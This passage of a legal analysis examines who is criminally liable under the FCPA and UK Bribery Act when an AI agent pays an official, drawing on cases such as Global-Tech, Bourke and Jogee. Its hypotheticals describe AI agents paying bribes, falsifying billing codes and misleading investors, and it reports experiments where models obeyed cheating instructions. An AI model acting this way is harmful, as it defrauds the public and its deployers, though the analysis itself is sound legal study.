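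The leading American case on wilful blindness is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a civil patent dispute. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply deep fryers to an American company. In Hong Kong, where the French firm SEB's fryers carried no American patent markings, Pentalpha bought one and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying, and he did not find SEB's patent.

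SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. The Court held that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took "deliberate actions" to avoid learning of it. The justices rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", because it required neither a high probability nor any active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, because the justices could think of no reason for it to hide the copying from its own lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

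Under this test, the manager who ignored the warning could argue that he lacked even knowledge. Ordering the engineer to stop sending him test results would be a deliberate action to avoid the facts, but if he only left a report unopened in his inbox, his lawyers would call that indifference.

Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that "[w]illful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by treating the two as equivalent. His objection has less force under the FCPA, because Congress itself wrote the high-probability rule for existing circumstances into the Act.

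The Second Circuit applied the idea to foreign bribery in *USA v. Bourke* (2011), which lawyers usually call *Kozeny* after another defendant. Viktor Kozeny planned to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company when the government privatised it. He agreed to pay officials millions of dollars and give them two thirds of the profits. Frederic Bourke set up a company that invested roughly $8 million in the scheme. The privatisation never happened. A jury convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the FCPA and of lying to the FBI.

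Prosecutors mainly argued that Bourke had known about the bribes. Kozeny's lawyer testified that he had explained the arrangement to him on a walk in Baku. But the judge also allowed the jury to find knowledge if Bourke had been aware of a high probability of bribery and had deliberately avoided confirming it. The evidence for this was substantial:

- Bourke knew that corruption was widespread in Azerbaijan and that people called Kozeny the "Pirate of Prague".
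- He helped set up separate American companies to shield investors from liability, and joined their boards instead of the board of Kozeny's company.
- In a recorded call with another investor and their lawyers, he wondered what they would do if someone told them over dinner about a bribe.
- A lawyer for another potential investor, with access to some of the same people, noticed the risk and advised his client against the deal.

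The appeals court upheld the conviction. It stressed that the trial judge had told jurors not to convict Bourke if he had only been negligent or had actually believed the transaction was legal.

Bourke's case is still weak authority for convicting the manager of bribery. The judge defined "corruptly" separately, as acting with an improper motive and intending to influence an official to misuse his position. The jury also had to find that Bourke intended the conspiracy to succeed. It could treat wilful blindness as knowledge of the bribes, but not as that intention. Bourke had repeatedly asked one of Kozeny's employees whether Kozeny was giving the officials enough money, which gave prosecutors other evidence that he intended the conspiracy to succeed.

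Prosecutors would also find it hard to charge the manager with conspiracy, the charge they brought against Bourke, because a conspiracy requires an agreement with another person and software cannot make one.

The manager's ignorance also concerned a future payment, since there was none yet when he started the AI agent. Kozeny's side was already paying officials while Bourke was investing, so there were payments for Bourke to confirm. The manager could have been wilfully blind to existing facts, such as the test results or the ownership of the firm, but the FCPA's high-probability rule does not extend to a future payment.

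In England, the person who deployed the agent is in an even better position under section 6, because a result that is only highly likely falls short of the virtual certainty that *Woollin* required. Prosecutors might instead try the second form of the general bribery offence if he believed that any official judging the bid would be wrong to take a fee. But it would be difficult to say that he gave a fee when he only thought the agent might pay one.

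### Taking a risk, or missing it

In 2025, the Law Commission gave an example of an AI system that misleads investors. The relevant crime, under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, is easier to prove than bribery because recklessness is enough. A person commits it by recklessly making a false statement while being reckless about whether it would induce someone else to enter an agreement. Even so, the Commission thought a conviction might be difficult.

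Knowledge is hard to prove because the company knew its AI system was writing to investors but was not aware of any particular statement. Recklessness would require the company to have been aware of a risk that the statements were false and to have taken that risk unreasonably. The AI system had learned by itself that false statements worked better, so its users might not have foreseen this or might have thought it very unlikely. Whether taking the risk was reasonable would also depend on how the developers had trained the system and how the company used it. Careful testing could therefore help the defence even though it had missed the problem.

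Some of this reasoning is already out of date, because a company that has read the more recent experiments on AI agents would struggle to claim that it was unaware of any risk. But proving recklessness would be of limited use against the medical supplier, because recklessness cannot substitute for a corrupt purpose or an intention to influence under any bribery offence in either country.

Negligence is even further from bribery. A 2025 law-firm article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise its income without breaking the law. After several months, the agent starts overcharging the government by using false billing codes. The article concludes that nobody at the hospital committed the fraud "knowingly" or "willfully", and that at worst somebody was negligent in failing to notice. Similarly, if nobody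 at the supplier foresaw the payment, a jury might think that the supplier should have tested its AI agent better, but that would not make anyone there guilty of bribery.

### Using something that is not itself guilty

A person can commit a crime through someone who does nothing wrong. English lawyers call that second person an innocent agent, a term unrelated to software agents. Krook gives the example of *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century case in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. She did not know it was poisoned, so she was not guilty, but her husband was guilty of murder. Krook quotes a textbook that compares the innocent agent to a puppet.

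The nearest American equivalent is section 2(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which prohibits "willfully" causing a criminal act and would cover the sales employee. Its text does not require a human to carry out the act, so it fits a deployer who uses an AI agent to get an official paid fairly well.

The English doctrine fits software less well. Innocent agents are people who could be guilty in other circumstances, such as young children or adults who have made a mistake. An AI agent can never be guilty, so calling it innocent adds nothing. The law would treat it like the apple in the poisoning case, although it behaves more like the wife because it decides where the harmful thing goes next.

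The simplest approach is to call the AI agent a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with a shopping assistant in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. On this view, the deployer made the payment himself. Section 6 of the *Bribery Act 2010* covers a person who gives an advantage "directly or through a third party", and a deployer who uses the agent only as his instrument gives it directly. In the United States, this approach could also let prosecutors avoid relying on the word "willfully" in section 2(b). That might help them against a company, since the FCPA's penalties for companies do not require wilfulness.

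Krook objects to describing AI agents as mere tools, because they plan and act. He suggests that a user who orders a crime would be guilty as an accessory or a conspirator. But software cannot commit a crime for an accessory to assist, and it cannot join a conspiracy, so prosecutors have a stronger case if they treat the deployer as the one who committed the bribery.

If the deployer wanted the payment made, the choice between these labels will rarely affect the verdict. The husband was guilty because he meant to kill, whether the poison reached his victim through a person or a machine. None of the labels helps the prosecution when the deployer did not want the payment, because they connect him with it but do not establish that it was his purpose.

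### An intention formed weeks earlier

Criminal law normally requires the guilty act and the guilty mind to coincide. If the deployer set up the AI agent on 1 March and it paid the official on 29 March, his lawyers might argue that he had no guilty mind that day because he was on holiday and thinking about something else.

This argument is weak. The deployer acts when he starts the AI agent with a goal and a payment account, and he has his purpose at that moment. The payment is the result of that act. Someone who posts a poisoned cake is guilty of murder if it kills the recipient, even if the sender is asleep at the time. He would also be guilty if he regretted posting it but did nothing to stop it arriving.

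The FCPA may allow prosecutors to avoid the problem. Its provision for American businesses without listed securities, *15 U.S.C. 78dd–2*, covers acts "in furtherance of" an "authorization of the payment of any money" as well as the payment itself. A prosecutor could argue that the deployer corruptly authorised a bribe, and so committed the offence, when he gave the AI agent access to the account on 1 March. A court might not agree, because he authorised payments in general and kept his hopes about the official to himself. The Bribery Act does not mention authorisation, so the section 6 offence would be complete only once the AI agent offered, promised or paid something.

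A long delay can still help the defence if something changed in the meantime. Suppose another employee rewrote the AI agent's goal on 15 March, or the supplier replaced the underlying model. The deployer could argue that this change caused the payment, and that he did not. The Law Commission warns that defendants may also call an AI system's unpredicted output an intervening cause, which would break the link between their conduct and the result. But a deployer who wanted an official paid would struggle to argue that the AI agent's payment was unconnected with his plan.

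### Does he need a particular official in mind?

The deployer probably does not need to have heard of the procurement official. The FCPA prohibits corrupt payments to "any foreign official" for the purpose of influencing "such foreign official". If the deployer wants the AI agent to pay whoever decides the tender, that purpose covers the procurement official once the agent identifies him. Section 6 is a little less clear, because it refers to an intention to influence a particular official, "F". But it would be strange if a briber could escape liability by telling an assistant to find out who was in charge and pay that person.

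Bourke's remarks on the recorded call were equally vague. He spoke of someone having taken care of "this minister of finance, or this minister of this or that". The Second Circuit considered the recordings the strongest evidence that he had deliberately avoided learning about bribes.

The poisoning case also helps prosecutors. The husband meant to kill his wife, and he was guilty of murder even though the poison killed their child. By analogy, a deployer who hoped that the AI agent would pay the health minister should still be liable if it paid the procurement official instead.

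The link between the deployer's intent and the bribe weakens as his wish becomes more general. If he wanted the AI agent to pay a competitor to withdraw from the tender, he intended a different crime, and that should not count as intent to pay a bribe he never considered. If he hoped that it would "play dirty", prosecutors would have to show that his hope included paying officials.

The form and size of the payment matter less. It makes little difference that the AI agent paid a firm rather than the official, because section 6 also covers an advantage that goes to someone else at the official's request or with his acquiescence. If the deployer expected the AI agent to buy the official an expensive dinner and it paid $40,000, the deployer already had the intention that bribery requires, and the larger sum would mainly affect his sentence.

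Krook goes further and suggests that a user may be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as a possible outcome. English law once applied that rule to people who committed crimes together, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intention. A deployer who wanted the AI agent to do something lawful but foresaw that it might pay an official would not be guilty on the basis of that foresight alone.

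### "Win, whatever it takes"

Managers often give instructions that could cover a crime without mentioning one. A senior manager might tell the AI agent to "win, whatever it takes", while privately intending it to pay an official only if the supplier cannot win honestly. His intention is conditional because it depends on something that may not happen.

A condition of this kind usually does not prevent a conviction. The statute in *Holloway v. United States* (1999) prohibited taking cars by force with intent to kill or seriously harm. The robbers had been ready to shoot only if a driver resisted, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this satisfied the intent requirement. The Model Penal Code takes the same view, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. The condition in "Pay him only if the written law of his country allows it" would remove that harm, but the one in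 "Pay him if we are losing" does not.

These rules apply only if bribery was part of what the manager had in mind. An instruction to do "whatever it takes" might mean working through the weekend or cutting the price. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has created an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that the user, who is shocked, had no criminal intent. The wording of an instruction may be evidence of what a manager wanted, but it is not enough if he did not have bribery in mind.

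A manager who wants the agent to pay a bribe if one is needed has a conditional purpose, while a manager who merely accepts the risk that it will pay one is reckless. Both might give the agent the same instruction, but only the first would be guilty of bribery.

### Leaving the AI agent running

Now suppose the manager deployed the AI agent innocently. He then discovers that it has paid the official, says nothing and leaves it running. A month later it pays an official at another hospital. Learning about the first payment afterwards does not make him guilty of it, but he might be guilty of the second.

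The manager's lawyers would say that he did nothing between the two payments, and that the criminal law rarely punishes people for doing nothing. An English court answered a similar argument in *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969). A driver had stopped his car on a policeman's foot, possibly by accident, and then refused for a while to move it. The court treated keeping the car there as a continuing act, so it was enough that he formed his intent later. Leaving an AI agent at work with the company's money looks similar. Prosecutors would have an easier case if the manager did something new, such as adding money to the account or assigning the next tender.

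Prosecutors would still need to prove the purpose of the person who deployed the agent. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* compares two prosecutions of companies whose customers were breaking the law. FedEx kept delivering for online pharmacies despite warnings from regulators that some were selling drugs illegally. Prosecutors charged it in 2014 but dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove intent. The managers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, did much more to help customers break the law. Staff edited the advertisements to hide that they were for prostitution and coached customers on how to avoid the site's own checks. A jury convicted three of its officers.

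The manager has less excuse than FedEx because the AI agent belongs to his company and he can switch it off. But the comparison suggests that prosecutors should look for acts that helped the agent pay officials, such as relabelling the first payment or raising the agent's spending limit so that it could make more. If he left the agent alone because he was busy, he was probably reckless.

Just Security also discusses a California woman whose dogs killed a neighbour after about thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the state's supreme court said that the crime required only that she was aware of endangering life. Ignoring warnings can therefore lead to a conviction for a very serious offence when conscious risk-taking is enough to commit it. Bribery requires more than that, so even thirty ignored payments would matter mainly as evidence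 that the manager wanted the next one.

One earlier payment does not usually make another virtually certain. But if the AI agent had hired the official's firm on a monthly retainer, the manager would know that another $40,000 was about to go to the official. If he also wanted to keep the official's support, he would have both the knowledge and the purpose that the FCPA requires for payments through third parties.

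### The deployer's rank

Where nobody foresaw the payment, the decision to deploy the AI agent was not made with corrupt intent, because the deployer wanted only the contract. The senior manager who wanted the official paid committed bribery in both countries, because he used the agent to make the payment. It does not matter that he acted weeks beforehand or did not know the official's name.

The manager who ignored the warning is probably not guilty if the jury believes that he merely suspected a payment and preferred not to know. Wilful blindness might establish some of his knowledge, but it would not prove that he had a corrupt purpose. He would be at real risk of conviction if the jury thought that he avoided the test results because he wanted the AI agent to pay and did not want anyone to stop it.

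Whether the supplier is guilty then depends on the rules of attribution, which lead to different results in the two countries for the same state of mind.

| The deployer's state of mind | American supplier | British supplier, senior manager as deployer | British supplier, mid-level employee as deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not foresee a payment | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Wanted the official paid | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
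| Ignored a warning | Guilty only if the jury infers that he wanted the payment | Guilty only if the jury infers that he intended to influence the official | Not guilty |

In English law, the employee's rank therefore still matters even if the corrupt intent lies in the decision to deploy. A mid-level employee who deploys an AI agent to bribe an official can go to prison, but his employer is not guilty of the bribery offence itself unless the employee's actual influence makes him a senior manager.

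A British company could not safely exploit this by having junior staff set up all its AI agents. If a senior manager wants an official paid and asks an unsuspecting employee to start the AI agent, the employee is an innocent agent in the traditional sense. The manager has committed the bribery through the employee and the software, and the company is guilty because of him.

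## What evidence would show what the deployer intended?

A manager who wants an official bribed has little reason to say so in writing. He can give the AI agent the lawful goal of winning a contract and let it choose how. Prosecutors would then have to infer his purpose from records such as the agent's instructions, test results and spending limits. Experiments on cheating suggest that many people who want a dishonest result will ask for it indirectly if they can.

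### Asking for profit instead of a lie

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, an article in *Nature*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported, so a false six paid more than an honest two. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple computer program report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways:

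- Explicit rules: they told the program which number to report for each possible roll.
- Examples: they chose one of three sets of sample reports to train it on. One set was honest, one reported only sixes, and one exaggerated some of the rolls.
- A general goal: they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who stayed honest |
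|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | About 75% |
| Program with examples | About 50% |
| Program with a general goal | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to use the program, gave almost the same results. The researchers counted only the "maximize accuracy" position as honest, so someone who moved the dial one notch away from it was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

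Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. They also asked participants about feelings such as guilt, but the answers showed no clear pattern. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of how people behave than of why. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) builds on this research with a theoretical model, but the model assumes that people's moral preferences stay fixed, so it does not test the explanation.

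In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as the deployer of an AI agent would. By their own account, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from a machine than from a human. Some only hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

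Humans and AI models differed much more in how they responded. When told to cheat as much as possible, three of the four models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. About half of the people given such instructions refused, even though refusing cost them money.

The researchers found a similar difference in a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Machines obeyed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing, while people obeyed about 25%. People often declared part of the income instead, but they were no more likely than machines to declare all of it.

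The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by late 2026, and newer ones may comply more or less often. But the results suggest that software is less likely than a sales representative to refuse a manager's improper request.

### What the experiments mean for a trial

Instructions that never mention a bribe are only weak evidence that the manager who wrote them did not want one. In the first experiment, most people who could get a dishonest result by setting a goal did so.

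The goal the manager gave the AI agent is also weak evidence of his intent. In the die-roll task, lying was the only way to earn more, so anyone who chose profit over accuracy was choosing dishonesty. But a medical supplier can win a contract by offering a lower price or better equipment, and nearly every honest deployer would also tell the agent to win. Prosecutors therefore need evidence that the manager expected the goal to lead to a bribe and wanted it to.

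Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, so prosecutors may have more evidence of intent than in an ordinary bribery case. A manager can hint to a sales representative in conversation, but has to instruct an AI agent through a system that may keep a copy.

### Instructions and their earlier versions

Earlier versions of the AI agent's instructions may reveal more about the deployer's intent than the final version does. Suppose the supplier's standard instructions ban payments to firms that officials own, and the manager deleted the ban for this tender only. A jury could reasonably conclude that he wanted the agent to be free to make such a payment. He might answer that the ban had been blocking lawful fees to hospital doctors who trained other staff on the equipment. His explanation would be fairly convincing if the supplier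 had received complaints about blocked fees before he made the change.

Investigators would also have to establish who wrote the instructions. The manager's account might contain text that an engineer drafted or that the manager copied from a template without reading it closely.

Ambiguous wording is risky evidence because readers may see more in it than the writer meant. In the die-roll study, independent raters thought 40% of the instructions asked for some cheating, while the writers admitted to 25%. Some writers may have understated their dishonesty, or the raters may have read too much into innocent phrases. Jurors could also read too much into "be creative with the hospital", especially because they would already know that the AI agent had paid the official.

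### Tests before deployment

Test results can show that the manager knew how the AI agent was likely to behave, provided he read them. They can be even more useful if he chose between versions of the agent. Suppose the supplier tested two versions in a simulated tender, and one paid the official in 30 of 50 runs while the other never did. If the manager saw these figures and chose the version that paid, prosecutors would have strong evidence that he wanted the bribe paid.

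Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. Choosing an agent for its dishonest record is another way to get a dishonest result without asking for it.

The manager could say that he chose the version because it was cheaper or won tenders more often. Investigators could check the second explanation by looking at the runs in which it paid no bribes. If it still won more tenders than the other version, he had an honest reason to prefer it. If it won more only when it paid bribes, the advantage he gives as his reason came from bribery.

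The engineer who ran the tests would know at least as much as the manager, but might have had no say in the choice. Running no tests would suggest only carelessness. If the manager saw the first few payments and then cancelled the remaining tests, that would suggest more than carelessness.

### Spending limits and approvals

A spending limit shows how much the AI agent could pay without asking anyone, but not necessarily what the manager wanted it to pay for. If the limit rose from $10,000 to $50,000 two days before the $40,000 payment, the timing would look suspicious. But the manager might have raised it to cover a deposit that the hospital required from every bidder, or the finance department might have raised it for all its AI agents that week.

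A low limit on what the AI agent could pay without approval would help the deployer, because someone who hoped the agent would pay a large bribe would be unlikely to insist on approving every payment above $1,000. The limit would help less if the deployer knew that the agent could split one fee into forty smaller payments.

If an employee approved the $40,000 payment, the approval record shows who agreed to it. But that person may have seen only an invoice from a consultancy, among 200 other requests that afternoon. The approval is much stronger evidence of intent if the screen also showed who owned the consultancy, or if the employee asked about the owner before approving.

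### Signed payment mandates

Some payment systems for AI agents keep a more formal record called a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what a user has authorised. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In its original design, a user who is present signs for the exact purchase and price. A user who wants the AI agent to buy something later signs a mandate that sets conditions, such as a maximum price.

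The protocol was designed mainly for shopping, and a supplier might pay a consultant by ordinary bank transfer, which would leave no mandate. If a mandate did exist, its value as evidence would depend on how specific it was. A mandate for $40,000 to the official's firm would make it very hard for the manager to claim that the AI agent chose the payee without him, though he could still say he thought the firm was a genuine consultancy. A mandate for "professional services up to $50,000" would show only that he let the AI agent hire someone, which is as consistent with innocence as with guilt.

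The signature also shows only that someone used the manager's digital key, and that person could have been an assistant with access to his phone.

### Alerts and the people who read them

Suppose the supplier's monitoring software sent the manager an alert about the payment in time to stop it. The mail server's records would show that the alert arrived, and perhaps that someone opened it, but not that the manager understood it. He may have been on holiday, or another AI agent may have summarised his messages and left out the alert.

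A reply to the alert is much better evidence of his intent. If he wrote "leave it until after the award", he had read the alert and decided to let the payment go ahead. If he instead forwarded it to the legal department for advice, that would support his defence, even if the lawyers answered too late.

### What the Justice Department asks about AI

American prosecutors have a separate reason to examine these records, because they consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to judge the programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision. A supplier that starts checking who owns its consultants after the bribe can therefore get some credit, even if its earlier controls were poor. The 2024 version also added questions about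 AI, including whether the company tests its systems and how quickly it can detect and correct bad decisions.

Attorney General Blanche's December 2026 memo adds to those questions. According to Robinson, one is whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions people gave, the decisions they made, the warnings they received and what the AI system did. Prosecutors may ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

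The memo doesn't require companies to keep particular records, but it tells prosecutors to consider whether "zero data retention" was a reasonable choice given the risks. Under zero data retention, the provider of an AI model doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's outputs. A medical supplier might choose it to protect patients' data, but could still keep its own log of payments and instructions. The memo also tells prosecutors to ask whether the company kept other evidence. If the manager switched to zero retention just after reading the test results, the timing might suggest that he had something to hide.

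Prosecutors should also examine what the company allowed the AI system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks. Smalley reports that companies should be ready to explain how management learns about incidents and responds to them.

Under the memo, technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough to show that a programme is effective. Experiments by Köbis and colleagues support this. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating by AI models more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity did. A supplier that banned payments to officials' firms in its instructions for every task would therefore have better evidence of a serious effort than one that relied on a general promise of integrity.

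A company can get credit for a well-designed compliance programme even if the programme fails to prevent misconduct, especially if the company finds the problem early enough to correct and report it. This credit mainly affects whether prosecutors bring charges and on what terms they settle.

A risk assessment warning that the AI agent might pay officials can help the supplier avoid a charge, because it is evidence of a careful compliance programme. But it can also hurt the supplier at trial, because it proves that the managers who read it knew about the risk. A supplier that avoided writing such assessments would have less to explain at trial, but would find it harder to persuade a prosecutor not to charge it.

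### A warning among thousands

Earlier warnings look clearer after a bribe than they did at the time. Monroy cautions in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a company might be like a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked and is responsible because he knew what the tiger could do. That reasoning suits a claim of carelessness, but in a bribery trial the jury has to decide whether the company intended a bribe to be paid.

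A single alert can be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that the supplier's AI agents make 100,000 payments a year, of which five are improper. The monitoring software flags four of the five, but it also flags 2% of the legitimate payments, or about 2,000. Only about one alert in 500 is then correct. A manager who dismissed a typical alert ignored a 0.2% chance of an improper payment, far below the high probability that wilful blindness requires. At trial, however, prosecutors would show the jury the one alert about the $40,000 payment.

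His lawyers should therefore show the jury the other 2,000 alerts. They would help him much less if this alert had named the procurement official as the firm's owner, because very few of the others would have been that specific.

How he handled the other alerts could also be evidence against him. If he closed them all within seconds, he was probably careless. But suppose he investigated most of them, and the only ones he closed without checking were about officials who were judging the supplier's bids. A jury could then reasonably infer that he wanted those payments to go through.

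## Which offences reach the company without its own corrupt intent?

If prosecutors cannot prove a corrupt purpose attributable to the supplier, they may look for an offence that does not require one. In the UK they would probably start with failure to prevent bribery. But that offence requires a person to have committed bribery, and there may be no such person when an AI agent chose to pay. Under American law, a company with securities registered in the United States must keep accurate books and adequate controls over its money, and it can break those rules without anyone there meaning to.

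### Failure to prevent bribery

Section 7 of the Bribery Act, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, makes a company guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone to win business, or a business advantage, for the company. It applies to British companies and to foreign ones that carry on part of their business in the UK, so it could cover an American supplier with a London sales office. Prosecutors do not have to show that any manager knew about the bribe, so lawyers often call this a strict liability offence, as Willkie's *Section 7 Offense* does.

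The label is accurate for the company's state of mind but not for the briber's. Under section 7, the associated person bribes someone "if, and only if" he "is, or would be, guilty" of an offence under section 1 or section 6. The words "would be" let prosecutors charge the company without first convicting or even charging him. They must still prove that he committed bribery, including the intention or knowledge that those sections require.

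The offence matters most when the sales employee wanted the official paid. Section 8 of the *Bribery Act 2010* defines an associated person as one who performs services for the company or on its behalf, and courts presume that an employee of any rank does. If the sales employee used the AI agent to bribe the official, the supplier failed to prevent his bribery, even though he is too junior for his purpose to be attributed to the supplier.

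If nobody foresaw the payment, no associated person committed bribery, even though the supplier's money reached an official. The result is the same if the relevant facts were scattered among several people. *Progress or stagnation?* (Ma and Ryder, 2025) describes failure-to-prevent offences as a move from individual culpability to systemic accountability. Section 7 makes only part of that move, because it doesn't cover a company whose systems fail badly without any individual committing a crime.

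### Could the AI agent be the associated person?

Section 8 defines an associated person by what he does, whatever his capacity. A court must look at all the relevant circumstances, not only the formal relationship. An AI agent that finds tenders, writes bids and hires consultants does much the same work as a sales representative. A prosecutor could add that Parliament wanted companies to control whoever wins business for them, and that replacing the representative with software should not remove the duty to do so.

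But section 8 covers only "a person". That word can include a company, but not software. Even if a court read it to include software, the AI agent would also have to be guilty under section 1 or section 6, which both apply only to a person.

Under section 7, courts disregard two facts when deciding whether a briber "would be" guilty: whether anyone has prosecuted him, and whether he has the close connection with the UK that the Act sometimes requires. The section does not direct them to imagine that the briber is a human being. A prosecutor might argue that an AI agent "would be" guilty if it were human, but a court that accepted this would be reading too much into the phrase and creating a new offence.

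### The deployer and the vendor

The person who deployed the agent fits the role of associated person more naturally, because he is usually an employee. But if he wanted only to win the contract, treating him as an associated person does not supply the missing corrupt intent.

The company that sold the AI agent might also qualify. It is a legal person, and if it runs the agent on its own servers and charges the supplier for winning tenders, it arguably performs services for the supplier. A vendor that only licenses a model for the supplier to set up looks more like a seller of equipment. In either case, prosecutors would have to prove that the vendor, or someone working for it, committed bribery, and its engineers have probably never heard of the hospital. The answer could change if the engineers had deliberately trained the agent to pay officials because customers win more tenders that way.

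Section 7 could make the supplier guilty if its AI agent had hired an independent human consultant who decided to pass part of his fee to the official, even though neither the supplier's staff nor its AI agent had chosen to pay a bribe. This is because the consultant performs services for the supplier and can be guilty of bribery. In the tender case, however, the firm belongs to the official. He receives the bribe, and receiving a bribe is a separate offence that section 7 does not cover. The supplier is therefore safer if its AI agent pays the official's firm directly than if the agent hires a corrupt middleman, a result that is hard to defend as policy.

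### Adequate procedures

A company has a defence to section 7 if it proves that it had adequate procedures designed to prevent associated persons from bribing. The government's guidance on the defence has six principles, which the later guidance on fraud copies. As Solicitors Journal's *Failure to prevent fraud* summarises them, a company should assess its risks, match its procedures to those risks, vet the people who act for it, train its staff, check regularly that the procedures work, and have leaders who are committed to them.

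Few juries have considered the defence. The first company to rely on it at a contested trial was Skansen Interiors, a British refurbishment contractor, according to Comsure's *The first contested "failure to prevent" case*. The jury convicted Skansen even though the company had reported to the authorities that its former managing director paid a £10,000 bribe to secure a £6 million contract.

The defence would help the supplier most in the sales-employee version, where section 7 is usually the only way to convict a large British company. Annual anti-bribery training would not impress a jury much if the employee could give an AI agent a payment account and a goal without anyone reviewing either. A rule requiring someone outside the sales team to check who owns each new payee would be far better evidence.

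If a senior manager wanted the bribe, prosecutors could avoid the defence by charging the supplier with bribery under the senior-manager test, which has no exception for good procedures. If nobody foresaw the payment, the supplier doesn't need a defence. Section 7 therefore gives a company a strong reason to supervise the employees who deploy AI agents, but much less reason to supervise what the agents do on their own.

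### Recent cases under section 7

On 1 May 2026 the SFO concluded a deferred prosecution agreement with the manufacturer Ultra Electronics over a failure to prevent bribery in Oman and Algeria. It was the SFO's first such agreement since 2021. Ultra must pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, according to Miller Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) reports that the investigation took eight years and that Ultra had used agents to seek the Algerian contracts.

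In another case, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) accuses United Insurance Brokers of failing to stop its American intermediaries from bribing officials in Ecuador in connection with contracts worth $38 million (SFO, *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*). The trial is scheduled for June 2027 (MLex, *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*) and would be the first time a jury has heard an SFO case of this kind.

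Both cases involved human intermediaries, so they offer little guidance on software. But the difference between a settlement and a trial could matter when an AI agent has paid the bribe. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) points out that a company may accept in negotiations that somebody paid a bribe, whereas a jury would examine every element of that person's offence. A supplier that wanted to settle might accept that its sales employee had meant the AI agent to pay, even if the evidence against him was weak.

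### Failure to prevent fraud

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence for fraud, in force since September 2025. It applies only to large organisations, which meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The organisation is guilty if an employee, agent, subsidiary or other associated person commits a listed fraud offence intending to benefit the organisation. It has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. As with bribery, prosecutors need not charge the associated person but must prove that person's offence to the criminal standard, so an AI agent's false statement is not enough on its own to convict the organisation.

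WilmerHale give the example of a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a contract has been signed, knowing that it has not been signed yet but probably will be. They think it would be largely irrelevant that the AI system made the error. Investigators would ask what the director knew, how he had instructed the system, and whether he chose not to check its draft.

This could help prosecutors convict the manager who ignored the warning. Suppose the supplier's bid included a declaration, written by the AI agent, that no hospital official had received money from the supplier. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, but the person need only know that his statement "might be" untrue. A manager who signed the declaration after hearing that a payment was highly likely knew that it might be untrue. If the jury also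 found him dishonest, and enough of the fraud took place in the UK, he could be guilty of fraud even though he had not intended to influence the official. The supplier could then be guilty of failing to prevent the fraud.

No court has yet tested the offence. In August 2026 the law firm Trowers & Hamlins knew of no reported prosecutions or deferred prosecution agreements, and none seems to have followed by early December. This is not very surprising because the offence does not cover conduct from before it took effect, and corporate investigations are slow. Parliament created a similar offence for tax evasion in 2017, but the tax authority brought its first corporate prosecution under it only in August 2025, as Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) reports.

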